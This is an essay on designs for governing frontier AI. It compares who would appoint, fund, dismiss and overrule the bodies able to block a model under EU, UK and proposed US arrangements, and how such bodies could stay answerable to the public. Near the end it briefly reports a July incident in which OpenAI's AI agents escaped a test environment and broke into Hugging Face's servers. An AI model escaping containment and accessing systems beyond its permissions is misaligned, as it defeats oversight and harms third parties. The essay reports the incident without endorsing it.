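The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, divides enforcement between the European Commission and national authorities, which supervise most uses of AI. The act requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" and requires governments to give them enough money and expert staff. It does not repeat the words "complete independence", which the judges emphasized in the German case, so a government could argue that a minister may give an AI authority some general instructions. The act is stricter about sensitive uses such as policing and border control, where the supervisors must be data protection authorities or bodies that meet the same conditions.

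For general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, the European Commission holds the power. It acts through the AI Office, which is part of one of its departments and has no separate legal identity. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and to fine a company that doesn't comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model but cannot order any action.

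Voters do not elect the Commission, and its members may not take instructions from national governments, so it is already partly insulated. But it is also a political body, because the European Parliament approves its members and can force them all to resign. The Commission also wants Europe to catch up in AI and plans to help pay for very large computing centres, which gives it a conflict of interest similar to the one Japan's nuclear regulator had before the Fukushima accident. The comparison is imperfect, because the leading AI companies are mostly American and the Commission has less reason to protect them. It might be more reluctant to act against a European company, or against an American one if the White House threatened tariffs in return.

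The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced public teams for testing frontier models, but it can't demand access to them, block a release or order a withdrawal. It tests models by agreement with their developers. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, under a minister's control, and no act of Parliament sets out its duties. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would make it an arm's-length body and turn companies' voluntary promises into legal duties, but the government then put off the bill.

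No British court could stop Parliament from giving the institute fixed terms, protection from dismissal and the power to ban a model. An ordinary act would be enough, as it was for the Bank of England.

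## Who would decide under the designs now proposed?

Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can almost certainly dismiss any federal official who has the power to block an AI model. Some of the designs Americans proposed in 2026 leave the decision with such an official but are meant to control how it is made. Others give part of the work to private bodies whose members the president can't dismiss. The designs also differ in who appoints the people in charge, who pays them and who can overrule them.

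### Officials who work for the president

John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, has been negotiating an AI safety bill with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would legally require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. By mid-September, the senators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

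Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause AI development until a new cabinet agency is in place, according to Gadinis's *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). As with any cabinet secretary, the Senate would have to confirm the agency's head, but the president could fire that person at any time.

The two plans differ in what happens if officials do nothing. Under Thune's plan, a model goes ahead unless somebody blocks it, so a president could let a dangerous one through by not acting. Under Sanders's pause, development stays stopped until the government acts. That protection would probably end once the agency opened, because its head could then approve whatever the president wanted.

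Other bills would give the work to existing departments. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes one by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut models down. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. The president can dismiss the heads of both departments.

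### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Under the bill, only the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or use inside the company, and only on the ground that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident, such as a cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage.

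This procedure would correct many of the faults of the June order against Anthropic. The secretary would normally have to warn the company and give it a chance to fix the problem. The first order would be provisional, requiring only a preliminary judgement about the risk and lapsing within 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to hand over the evidence and show that it was adequate. To issue a final order, the secretary would have to set out the facts and reasons in writing. That order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with some redactions, and send Congress every order within three days.

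Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could challenge a final order in court, but it could challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The government could therefore have kept Fable 5 offline for the same 19 days with a provisional order, without any court deciding whether it had a good reason.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like Howard Lutnick's would be unenforceable if it relied on that ground. An administration might avoid this limit by giving another reason, such as keeping American technology from a rival. The bill also doesn't require the secretary to restrict any model, so a president who wanted a dangerous one released could tell the secretary not to act.

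The bill might not cover some of the most capable models. Like California's law, it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that most of Anthropic's 2026 models reportedly did not reach. Officials could raise this threshold but not lower it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly complains that the government would see a lot under the bill but could act only on large events.

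### Auditors licensed by the government

Under the FRONTIER Act, private auditors called independent verification organisations would do most of the routine oversight. An under secretary of commerce for AI security, appointed by the commerce secretary, would license them. Any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier would have access to the developer's records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate.

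Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier can't establish this by testing alone, because somebody has to decide how many deaths to risk for benefits such as faster medical research. Tucker and Christiano would leave such choices to people voters can remove. The bill would give an official a part in the decision, since the under secretary would have to approve each verifier's methods, but legislators would not vote on it.

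Verifiers could only recommend changes. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to report, but the bill itself sets no penalty for ignoring a recommendation. It leaves the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action is required. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary would decide what to do.

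Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes AI governance, thinks competing verifiers and CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models, should measure how dangerous models are, and elected institutions should decide what to do about it. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, he argues that protection from dismissal never kept politics out of agencies, because commissioners still had much to lose by defying a president. He would "insulate the facts" instead, arguing that no administration can make an awkward result disappear if many people can see the findings.

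An anonymous reader commenting below the article asks why an administration that had just overridden Anthropic's assessment of Fable 5 would respect a measurement it disliked. Freedman's design doesn't solve this problem, because he deliberately leaves the decisions to politicians and the verifiers' findings would not bind anyone.

The commenter adds that auditing works because law and liability back auditors' independence. The FRONTIER Act would remove most of the liability. After a catastrophe, people could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence, which could happen if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards.

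The developer would also choose its own verifier. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts, received $52 million from the energy company in 2000, less than 1 per cent of Andersen's revenue. Only a few AI developers are large enough to need a verifier under the bill, so each verifier might depend on one or two of them for most of its income.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In their experiment, published in 2013, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a common fund and knew their readings might be rechecked. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and their factories polluted less. The FRONTIER Act would still let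 developers choose their verifiers, but it requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office would report on this every year.

### A FINRA for AI

A self-regulatory organisation would have more power than an auditor. The usual example is FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. The brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

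In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called for a similar body for frontier AI. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering such a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes Google's proposed process, in which companies would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

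These plans omit most of the details that determine who would be in charge. Even the supervisor of Bessent's body is uncertain. Reports in July named the SEC, but Gadinis wrote in September that the body would answer to a Treasury official. Mark Thomas, a law graduate who formerly worked at the White House budget office, supplies many of the missing details in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). He had proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AI that April.

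His organisation would have a board of governors with staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove a member. Independent governors would outnumber those from industry by two or three. AI developers would jointly elect the industry governors instead of each getting a seat, so that no single company could easily push through rules that hurt its rivals. Staff would test models, including those that companies use only internally, and no one could deploy a model until it passed.

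A new independent governor would need votes from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independent ones. Thomas wants governors whom both sides respect. But on a board like FINRA's, with 12 public governors and 10 from industry, five industry governors could block any candidate. The companies would have a veto over the people meant to keep them from dominating the board.

A government agency, which Thomas would build from part of CAISI, would supervise the organisation. It could veto new governors, reject the budget, hear appeals and punish the organisation for failing to enforce its rules. It could also demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write one itself if the response was inadequate. The agency would issue most fines and most orders to suspend models already in use.

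The Constitution requires some of this control. American courts don't let Congress hand lawmaking power to private parties, and in 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers set wages for their competitors. A self-regulatory organisation's rules therefore need government approval, and some courts have suggested that the supervising agency must also be able to change them. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI company whose model had failed the organisation's tests could cite that ruling to argue that the government must review the decision before it takes effect.

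A president who controls the supervising agency would therefore still have a good deal of influence. Thomas would require the agency to give reasons for changing a rule, limit the subjects it could touch and let courts review disputes. He also relies on the president's inability to fire the governors. That protection could fail if the government had too large a role in choosing them. The Supreme Court held in 1995 that Amtrak, the passenger railway, counted as part of the government for constitutional purposes, because Congress had created it to pursue public goals and the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its directors.

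Thomas proposes funding the organisation through a charge on companies that sell computing power, and they would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it. This would make the organisation less dependent on any one developer. The organisation could also pay engineers around $1 million a year, which Congress is unlikely to allow for civil servants.

People may still object to letting companies help write their own safety rules. In September, groups ranging from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed a letter to the Senate asking that the government, not AI companies, set binding standards (ARI, 2026). Council on Foreign Relations experts also warn that the public would not trust a body that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality and tests only for the risks that companies and security agencies fear.

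### How accountants wrote their own rules

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks nearly all these plans are flawed because they give the final say to an official whom the president can fire. He would copy the way international accounting standards developed. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write the standards, and for 25 years it ran like a club. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 reformers separated the board that wrote the standards from the industry that funded it. Board members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

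For AI, Gadinis wants a written standard for what developers must do and auditors to check that they did it. He argues that companies have already built much of this system. Every leading developer publishes a safety framework listing the abilities that would stop a launch, but no independent person checks that the company followed it.

This design protects the people who write the rules better than most of the others do. But the reforms took decades, and the standards became binding only where governments adopted them. A board of this kind could not block an AI model unless a law required models to meet its standard.

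Private standard-setters can also give in to political pressure. In the early 1990s the American accounting board proposed that companies count the stock options they gave employees as an expense. Companies protested, the Senate voted 88 to 9 to condemn the idea, and the board backed down. It imposed the rule only in 2004, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. An AI standards board that made a popular model illegal could expect at least as much pressure.

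### A safety board inside a government project

Some people expect the US government to take charge of AI development. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Some proposals for a centralised project include a technical safety board that could stop the training or use of a dangerous system.

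Such a board would not depend on company money, but it would work for the organisation whose system it had to judge. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar conflict of interest before Fukushima. Secrecy would make matters worse, because rival companies and university researchers could no longer point out the project's mistakes, and the public might never learn that the board had objected.

The president could probably dismiss the board's members and would have a strong claim to overrule them on a military project. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons plants, works under a similar limit. It can only make recommendations, but the energy secretary must publicly explain any rejection. A law for an AI project could require a president who overrules the safety board to do so in writing and tell Congress. That wouldn't stop a determined president,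 but it would prevent the project's managers from quietly ignoring the board.

### Insulated bodies inside companies

Some AI companies have set up bodies that are supposed to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The trust elects a majority of the company's directors, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, published in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The seven founders hold, through a company they own, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else, so public shareholders have almost no control.

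The trustees are therefore well protected from investors who want faster growth, but they don't run the company. If the directors they chose released a model too soon, the trustees could elect different ones, but that would take time. The trust's power has no end date, though Anthropic said when it announced the trust in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

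The events at OpenAI in November 2023 show that a board with legal power may be unable to enforce its decisions in a crisis. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and investors had no right to choose its members. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Many of the employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

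The board had the right to dismiss Altman under the company's rules, but hardly anyone whose cooperation it needed accepted the decision, and the board gave employees little reason to change their minds. The dispute was not about blocking a particular model, so a company board might still be able to do that. But a board that ordered a profitable model withdrawn could face the same threat from the same people.

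A company doesn't need public authority to keep its own product off the market. Gadinis recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic judged its most capable model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, though no law required this. But releasing a model can create risks for people who have no say in the company, and neither the trustees' expertise nor their lack of shares gives them the right to accept those risks on other people's behalf. The trustees also can't stop a competitor from releasing a similar model.

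Public officials can give a company's safety committee some authority by making the company's promises enforceable. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent would keep the power to halt a model's release. Voters elect both attorneys general, who can now hold OpenAI to that promise. But OpenAI still chooses the committee's members and decides how much risk is too much.

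### Trading politicians for companies

The table compares the designs. The entries for Thune's and Sanders's plans are incomplete because they rely on press accounts, and the entries for the government project describe the most likely arrangement.

| Design | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | Who pays | Who can block a model | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government office (Thune) | Not yet public | The president, directly or through a department head | Not yet public | The government, before release | Federal courts |
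| Cabinet agency (Sanders) | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president | Congress | The agency, after a pause on all development | The president |
| Licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | The developer, from firms the government has licensed | The developer, or the government by revoking the licence | The developer | Only the commerce secretary, in an emergency | Federal courts, for final orders |
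| Self-regulatory organisation (Thomas) | The board, subject to the supervisor's veto | Only the board | Sellers of computing power | The organisation before release, the supervisor afterwards | The supervisor, then federal courts |
| Standards board (Gadinis) | A foundation, subject to regulators' veto | The foundation | The foundation | Nobody, unless a law adopts the standard | Governments that decline to adopt the standard |
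| Safety board in a government project | The president or the project's head | The president | The government | The board, within the project | The president |
| Anthropic's trust | The trust elects most directors | The trust, for those directors | Anthropic | The company, for its own models | Stockholders, by changing the trust |

Decision-makers who are better protected from the president are usually more exposed to companies. The president can't dismiss Thomas's governors, but industry can veto who joins them. The president can't dismiss a verifier's staff either, but the developer they inspect is also their client. Boeing similarly paid the employees who checked the 737 MAX on its regulator's behalf. Anthropic's trustees are the most independent of politicians, but they are part of the company they are meant to restrain.

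Industry can also influence government offices. Amazon and other companies called officials before the order against Fable 5, and a firm that can persuade the president doesn't need the regulator's support.

Some designs reduce this exposure more than others. The Council on Foreign Relations experts would have companies pay for shared testing equipment, but only money from outside the AI industry could fund the people who define what counts as safe. They compare letting the industry pay those people to the way credit-rating agencies took fees from the issuers of the investments they rated, and gave high marks to many that collapsed in 2008. They also note a concern about FINRA that public members' interests can change over time, so that even a board with a public majority may stop putting the public first.

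None of the designs with a published text or detailed blueprint has legislators vote on how much risk is acceptable. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers and the under secretary would weigh risks against benefits, while Thomas's board would write the rules. So auditors, appointed officials or a board partly drawn from industry would make the decision that experts have the weakest claim to make.

### What had become law by early December 2026

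Congress had enacted none of these designs. President Trump's order of 2 June set up only the voluntary review of new models. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), the final order expressly rejected mandatory licensing and asked for 30 days' access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. That draft would have raised CAISI's budget from $15 million to $100 million a year and overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* from Trahan's office. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, has no time limit on overriding state laws.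 It had five original cosponsors, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). By mid-September, no AI safety bill had enough support to advance.

States have done more. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, but the law doesn't let an official block a release. Gadinis says the state registered auditors in September. Trahan's office also lists safety laws in New York and Illinois, and Freedman says Connecticut and Virginia have passed bills on independent verification.

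The FRONTIER Act would bar states from requiring audits of developers' catastrophic risks, or any approval connected with those risks before developers release a model. A state could otherwise set up a regulator that the president doesn't control, so the bill would remove one of the few remaining ways to create an insulated public body. In return, state attorneys general could sue developers that broke the bill's reporting and auditing rules.

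Trump is the main obstacle in Washington. In September he called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves. Thune disagreed and told reporters that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). He later said in an interview that Trump was "not really dug in" on the question (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). If Thune is wrong and Trump vetoes a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

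Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a group on 19 November to prepare for this work. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* that they cited a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The group has not yet chosen a design. It plans to refine and endorse bills, and to convene developers, officials and independent experts to brief lawmakers after serious incidents.

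## How could an insulated AI safety body stay answerable to the public?

Voters can keep control of an insulated body without deciding its cases. Their representatives can set its goal, require it to explain its decisions, let outsiders challenge them, and overrule a decision that most people still reject after a reasonable delay. Existing bodies work under such arrangements, all of which have weaknesses that an AI safety law would inherit.

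### A goal that legislators vote on

The *Bank of England Act 1998* requires the bank to keep prices stable and, subject to that, to support the government's policy for growth and employment. Because price stability comes first, the bank cannot excuse high inflation by pointing to jobs. Each year the Treasury defines price stability, currently as 2 per cent inflation, and the bank decides how to achieve it.

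Canada's arrangement is looser because the Bank of Canada's statute describes its purpose only in general terms, as Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl (2025) explain in *Don't Take It for Granted*. The 2 per cent inflation target comes from an agreement with the government that is renewed every five years. In 2021 the Bank and the government kept the target but added passages about other aims, especially employment. Parliament did not have to vote on the change, so a goal set outside the statute can change gradually without anyone in particular choosing the new one.

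An AI board's mandate could be as narrow as banning models that increase a novice's ability to carry out a biological attack by more than a stated amount. Such a mandate would cover only the dangers legislators had thought of, so if testers found that a model could copy itself onto other companies' computers, the board would have to ask for a new law. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) calls on Congress to set up a commission of legislators, developers and independent experts that would report within six months. A permanent version could draft additions to the board's mandate, though Congress would still have to pass them.

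### Reasons that people can test

Regulators of digital technology have to move fast, adapt rules beyond what legislators originally intended, and cooperate with companies. Moss (2025), in *Digital Regulation and Questions of Legitimacy*, argues that working this way distances them from the public and brings them closer to the industry. He starts from the philosopher Rainer Forst's "right to justification", under which people affected by a decision may demand reasons for it and must have a real chance to test and shape those reasons. He does not want to hand the decisions back to politicians or leave them to experts.

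This right requires more than publishing information. Moss asks whether ordinary people can understand the information, whether it reaches them, and whether it explains why the regulator chose this rule over others. The Bank of Canada explains its decisions fairly well. It announces interest rates on eight fixed dates a year, takes questions from journalists and publishes summaries of its council's discussions, though few Canadians read them. An AI board could reach more people by requiring the developer of a withdrawn model to show anyone who opens it a notice with the limit the model exceeded and a link to the evidence.

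Drawing on Forst, Moss argues that people are more likely to accept a decision they disagree with under four conditions: they have heard the reasons for it, most other people support it, nobody could reasonably reject it on moral grounds, and they can reopen it later. A board that blocks a popular model fails the second condition by definition. It then has to rely more on explaining its decision and letting people reopen it, and the experiments on fair procedures suggest that these measures only partly make up for the lack of majority support. Moss says that researchers would still have to test whether his approach increases acceptance.

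### Judges who know less than the regulator

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo 2025) looks at how American courts supervise agencies that understand their subjects far better than judges do. A court can check whether an agency gave its true reasons and considered all the evidence, even if the judges can't tell whether its decision was right.

In 1981, for example, the US road safety agency dropped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It reasoned that drivers would detach the belts. The Supreme Court set the decision aside in 1983 because the agency had never explained why, if the belts were useless, it didn't just require airbags. The Court didn't claim to know how many lives airbags would save.

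That took two years, which is longer than most AI models stay on the market. A company could win its case after its model had become obsolete, so an AI law would need to require a first ruling within weeks. Courts are also better at catching careless reasoning than bad judgement, so a board that documented everything and still misjudged the danger would probably win.

### What happens if nobody votes

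A fixed review date forces legislators to reconsider a power they have given away, but its effect depends on what happens if they do nothing. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years. Polls in 2004 found that about two-thirds of Americans wanted to keep the ban, but it lapsed because its opponents only had to prevent a vote on renewing it.

Canada's reviews of its inflation target have the opposite problem. The Bank of Canada's research has repeatedly found no compelling case for a different approach, which may mean that the target is right or that the review has become a formality.

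The general limit on AI risk should probably stay in force until legislators vote to change it. If it expired automatically, a deadlocked legislature could allow the release of a dangerous model without ever deciding to. An emergency order against a single model should lapse unless the board makes a new finding. Otherwise a hurried decision could last for years because nobody had a reason to revisit it.

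### Overruling the body in public

Canada's government gained the power to direct the central bank after a dispute that no existing rules covered. Around 1960 the bank's governor, James Coyne, criticised the government in speeches, and ministers complained that his monetary policy was too tight. In 1961 the government introduced a bill declaring the governor's post vacant. The House of Commons passed it, but the Senate rejected it, and Coyne then resigned. The next governor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on condition that the government clarify who had final authority. Since 1967 the finance minister has been able to give the bank a written directive, which the government must publish with its reasons. Kronick and colleagues note that people expect the governor to resign at once if the minister issues one.

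In Britain, *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998) of the Bank of England Act lets the Treasury direct the bank only in "extreme economic circumstances" and after consulting its governor. The direction takes effect immediately but lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. Even with their approval, it lapses after three months.

The notwithstanding clause in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms limits the power of courts by letting Parliament or a provincial legislature declare that a law applies despite certain Charter rights, including freedom of religion and expression. The declaration expires after five years, by which time voters will have had an election, but the legislature can renew it.

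| Power | Who uses it | Main conditions | Longest duration | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive to the Bank of Canada | Finance minister | Publication with reasons, and notice to Parliament within 15 sitting-period days | The period stated in the directive | None |
| Reserve power over the Bank of England | Treasury | Extreme circumstances, and approval by both Houses within 28 days | Three months | None |
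| Notwithstanding clause | Parliament or a provincial legislature | An express declaration in a statute | Five years, renewable | 26 from 1982 to 2026, besides renewals |

Ministers confirmed in UKPOL's *Lord Barnett* (2014) that the Treasury had not used its power of direction, even in the financial crisis. The power may still have an effect, because a governor who fears a direction may give way before one arrives. A submission to the UK Parliament describes "the spectre of the powers of direction operating in the background".

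The notwithstanding clause was also rarely used for a while. Legislatures used it once between 2002 and 2017, then 12 times from 2018 onward. Koshan's *The Notwithstanding Clause x 4 in Alberta* describes how Alberta invoked it four times in one month in late 2025, through two statutes, one of which ended a teachers' strike. Public anger sometimes checks its use. Ontario repealed a similar law within two weeks in 2022, after unions threatened a general strike. More often, governments have faced few consequences for using the clause.

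Governments probably use some override powers less often than others in large part because using them does the government more harm. A government that forced its central bank to cut rates would lose the governor and alarm investors, who would demand higher interest on its debt. Kronick and colleagues want to strengthen this deterrent by making the finance minister put a motion to Parliament before issuing a directive, which would give the opposition and the markets time to react. An AI override would lack this deterrent, because investors would probably welcome a vote that put a profitable model back on sale. The power could therefore become as routine as the notwithstanding clause unless the law made it harder to use.

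One way is to require legislators to wait for a finding before they can override it. Quebec invoked Canada's notwithstanding clause in advance when it banned many public employees from wearing religious symbols at work, so it never had to defy a ruling that the ban violated anyone's rights. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted this in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), decided on 27 November. CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026) quotes the chief justice as writing that a legislature needs neither an earlier court decision nor any substantive justification. But the court also held, by four votes to three, that judges may still declare such a law inconsistent with the Charter, although the law stays in force. It made no such declaration about the religious symbols ban. *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding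 clause uses* (Mach, 2026) reports that lawyers expect the ruling to encourage more challenges.

An AI law could go further and let legislators override the board only after it has published its finding, which would stay on the record. Legislators could still allow the model's release, but they couldn't deny that the board had warned them.

### Who is able to object?

Pettit argues that citizens control government partly by challenging its decisions. Cohen and Suzor (2024) apply this idea to AI companies in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*. They argue that effective challenges need people who can organise, power divided among several institutions, and information that doesn't come only from those in charge.

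Their example of a successful challenge is Australia's "robodebt" scheme, in which the government used an automated calculation to demand repayments from welfare recipients, often unlawfully. Individual complaints, a whistleblower, press coverage, a class action, the ombudsman and several Senate inquiries all added pressure, but no single institution stopped the scheme. A royal commission later established what had gone wrong. Even with so many channels for challenge, the scheme ran for about four years before the government gave up the calculation.

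Most procedures for contesting AI decisions accept only individual complaints. That works for someone whose account a company has closed, but not for millions of people who each face a slightly higher risk. A law could let recognised public interest groups challenge an AI board's approvals, just as a developer can challenge its refusals. The law could also separate the staff who test models from the members who decide and the tribunal that hears appeals. Cohen and Suzor want these institutions to be "semi-autonomous", meaning independent enough to object to each other's decisions but still subject to some control. They think OpenAI's board failed in 2023 partly because it could dismiss the chief executive without having to persuade anyone, and so gave no convincing reasons.

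Companies can also use all these channels, and can fund sympathetic groups to do the same. Cohen and Suzor would limit access by objective criteria. An obvious criterion would be whether a group discloses its funding.

### Citizens chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot to resemble the population. Its members hear from experts and advocates, discuss a question for several days or months, and vote on recommendations.

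Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens took up abortion in 2016, when the constitution banned it in nearly all cases. In April 2017, 64 per cent of its members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason. Politicians had thought the country far more cautious, but 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the ban in a referendum a year later. In 2004, an assembly in British Columbia voted 146 to 7 for a new electoral system. In a referendum, 58 per cent of voters backed the proposal, just short of the 60 per cent required, but only 39 per cent did in a second referendum in 2009. Fred Cutler and colleagues found that voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal in the first referendum, partly because they saw its members as ordinary people.

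An assembly can backfire if the government doesn't follow its recommendations, as in France. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. In 2021, the members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken their work into account. People outside an assembly seem to react similarly. In 2023, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere tested this by having 3,102 Belgians read about an imaginary decision. Political support was higher with an assembly than without one if the government adopted the recommendations, but lower if the government ignored them.

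An assembly could help decide the acceptable level of risk, which is the decision an expert board is least entitled to make. It would be much less useful for judging whether a test of a model was sound. An assembly's members also answer to nobody. Moss cites the political theorist Jane Mansbridge's worry that letting such panels make binding decisions might replace one insufficiently accountable group with another. Legislators could prevent this by voting on a limit the assembly recommends, but they would have to explain any departure from the recommendation to avoid the French result.

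### Trials by AI companies

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to write and vote on principles for an AI model. This trial, Collective Constitutional AI, produced 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. The public's list overlapped by about half with the principles Anthropic had written for its own model, and put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained a small research model on the public's list. It showed less social bias than a comparison model trained on the company's list and did about as well on language and maths tests.

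The public still had little power over Anthropic. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) rates such trials on a scale called Democracy Levels, which measures how much of a decision an organisation has handed over.

- At level 0, the organisation decides alone.
- At level 1, a public process informs its decision.
- At level 2, the result takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance.
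- At level 3, the result is binding.
- At level 4, certain events, such as the launch of a new model, automatically start a binding process.
- At level 5, the public process also controls when and how to hold such processes.

Ovadya and colleagues put Anthropic's trial at level 1 because the company chose what to do with the results, though it later used one of the public's principles to train a model that it released. They also put Meta's public forums on AI at level 1. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 for its rulings on individual posts, but its members are not a representative sample of the public. Because an organisation can score high by giving power to a small group of experts, the framework also covers whether participants are representative, well informed and hard to manipulate. If the process is poor, moving up the scale would bind everyone to a poor decision.

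A legislature could use level 2 for an AI risk limit. The assembly's figure would become law unless legislators rejected it in a roll-call vote within, say, three months. Legislators reluctant to vote for the figure could let it stand. That makes a limit more likely but also lets them avoid responsibility for it.

### Evidence that nobody can publish

Some of an AI board's evidence would help attackers if published, so outsiders would have to check it in private. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court shows how secret review can go wrong. From 2006, it repeatedly approved the collection of phone records from most of the country after hearing only the government's side. The public learned of this from a leak in 2013. In 2015, an ordinary appeals court ruled that the programme went beyond what the law allowed. Congress then ended it and provided for outside lawyers to argue against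 the government in important cases.

Britain uses security-cleared lawyers called special advocates to challenge secret evidence on behalf of people who aren't allowed to see it. Once the advocates have seen the evidence, they can rarely discuss the case with the person they represent, which makes it hard to find out whether there is an innocent explanation. An AI board would have less of this problem, because a developer can normally see what its own model did. The public and rival scientists would not see the evidence, so a special advocate could represent them, for instance by arguing that the board had approved a model on weak evidence. Baird's proposal to place independent reviewers inside the companies would give the advocate a source of information besides the board and the developer.

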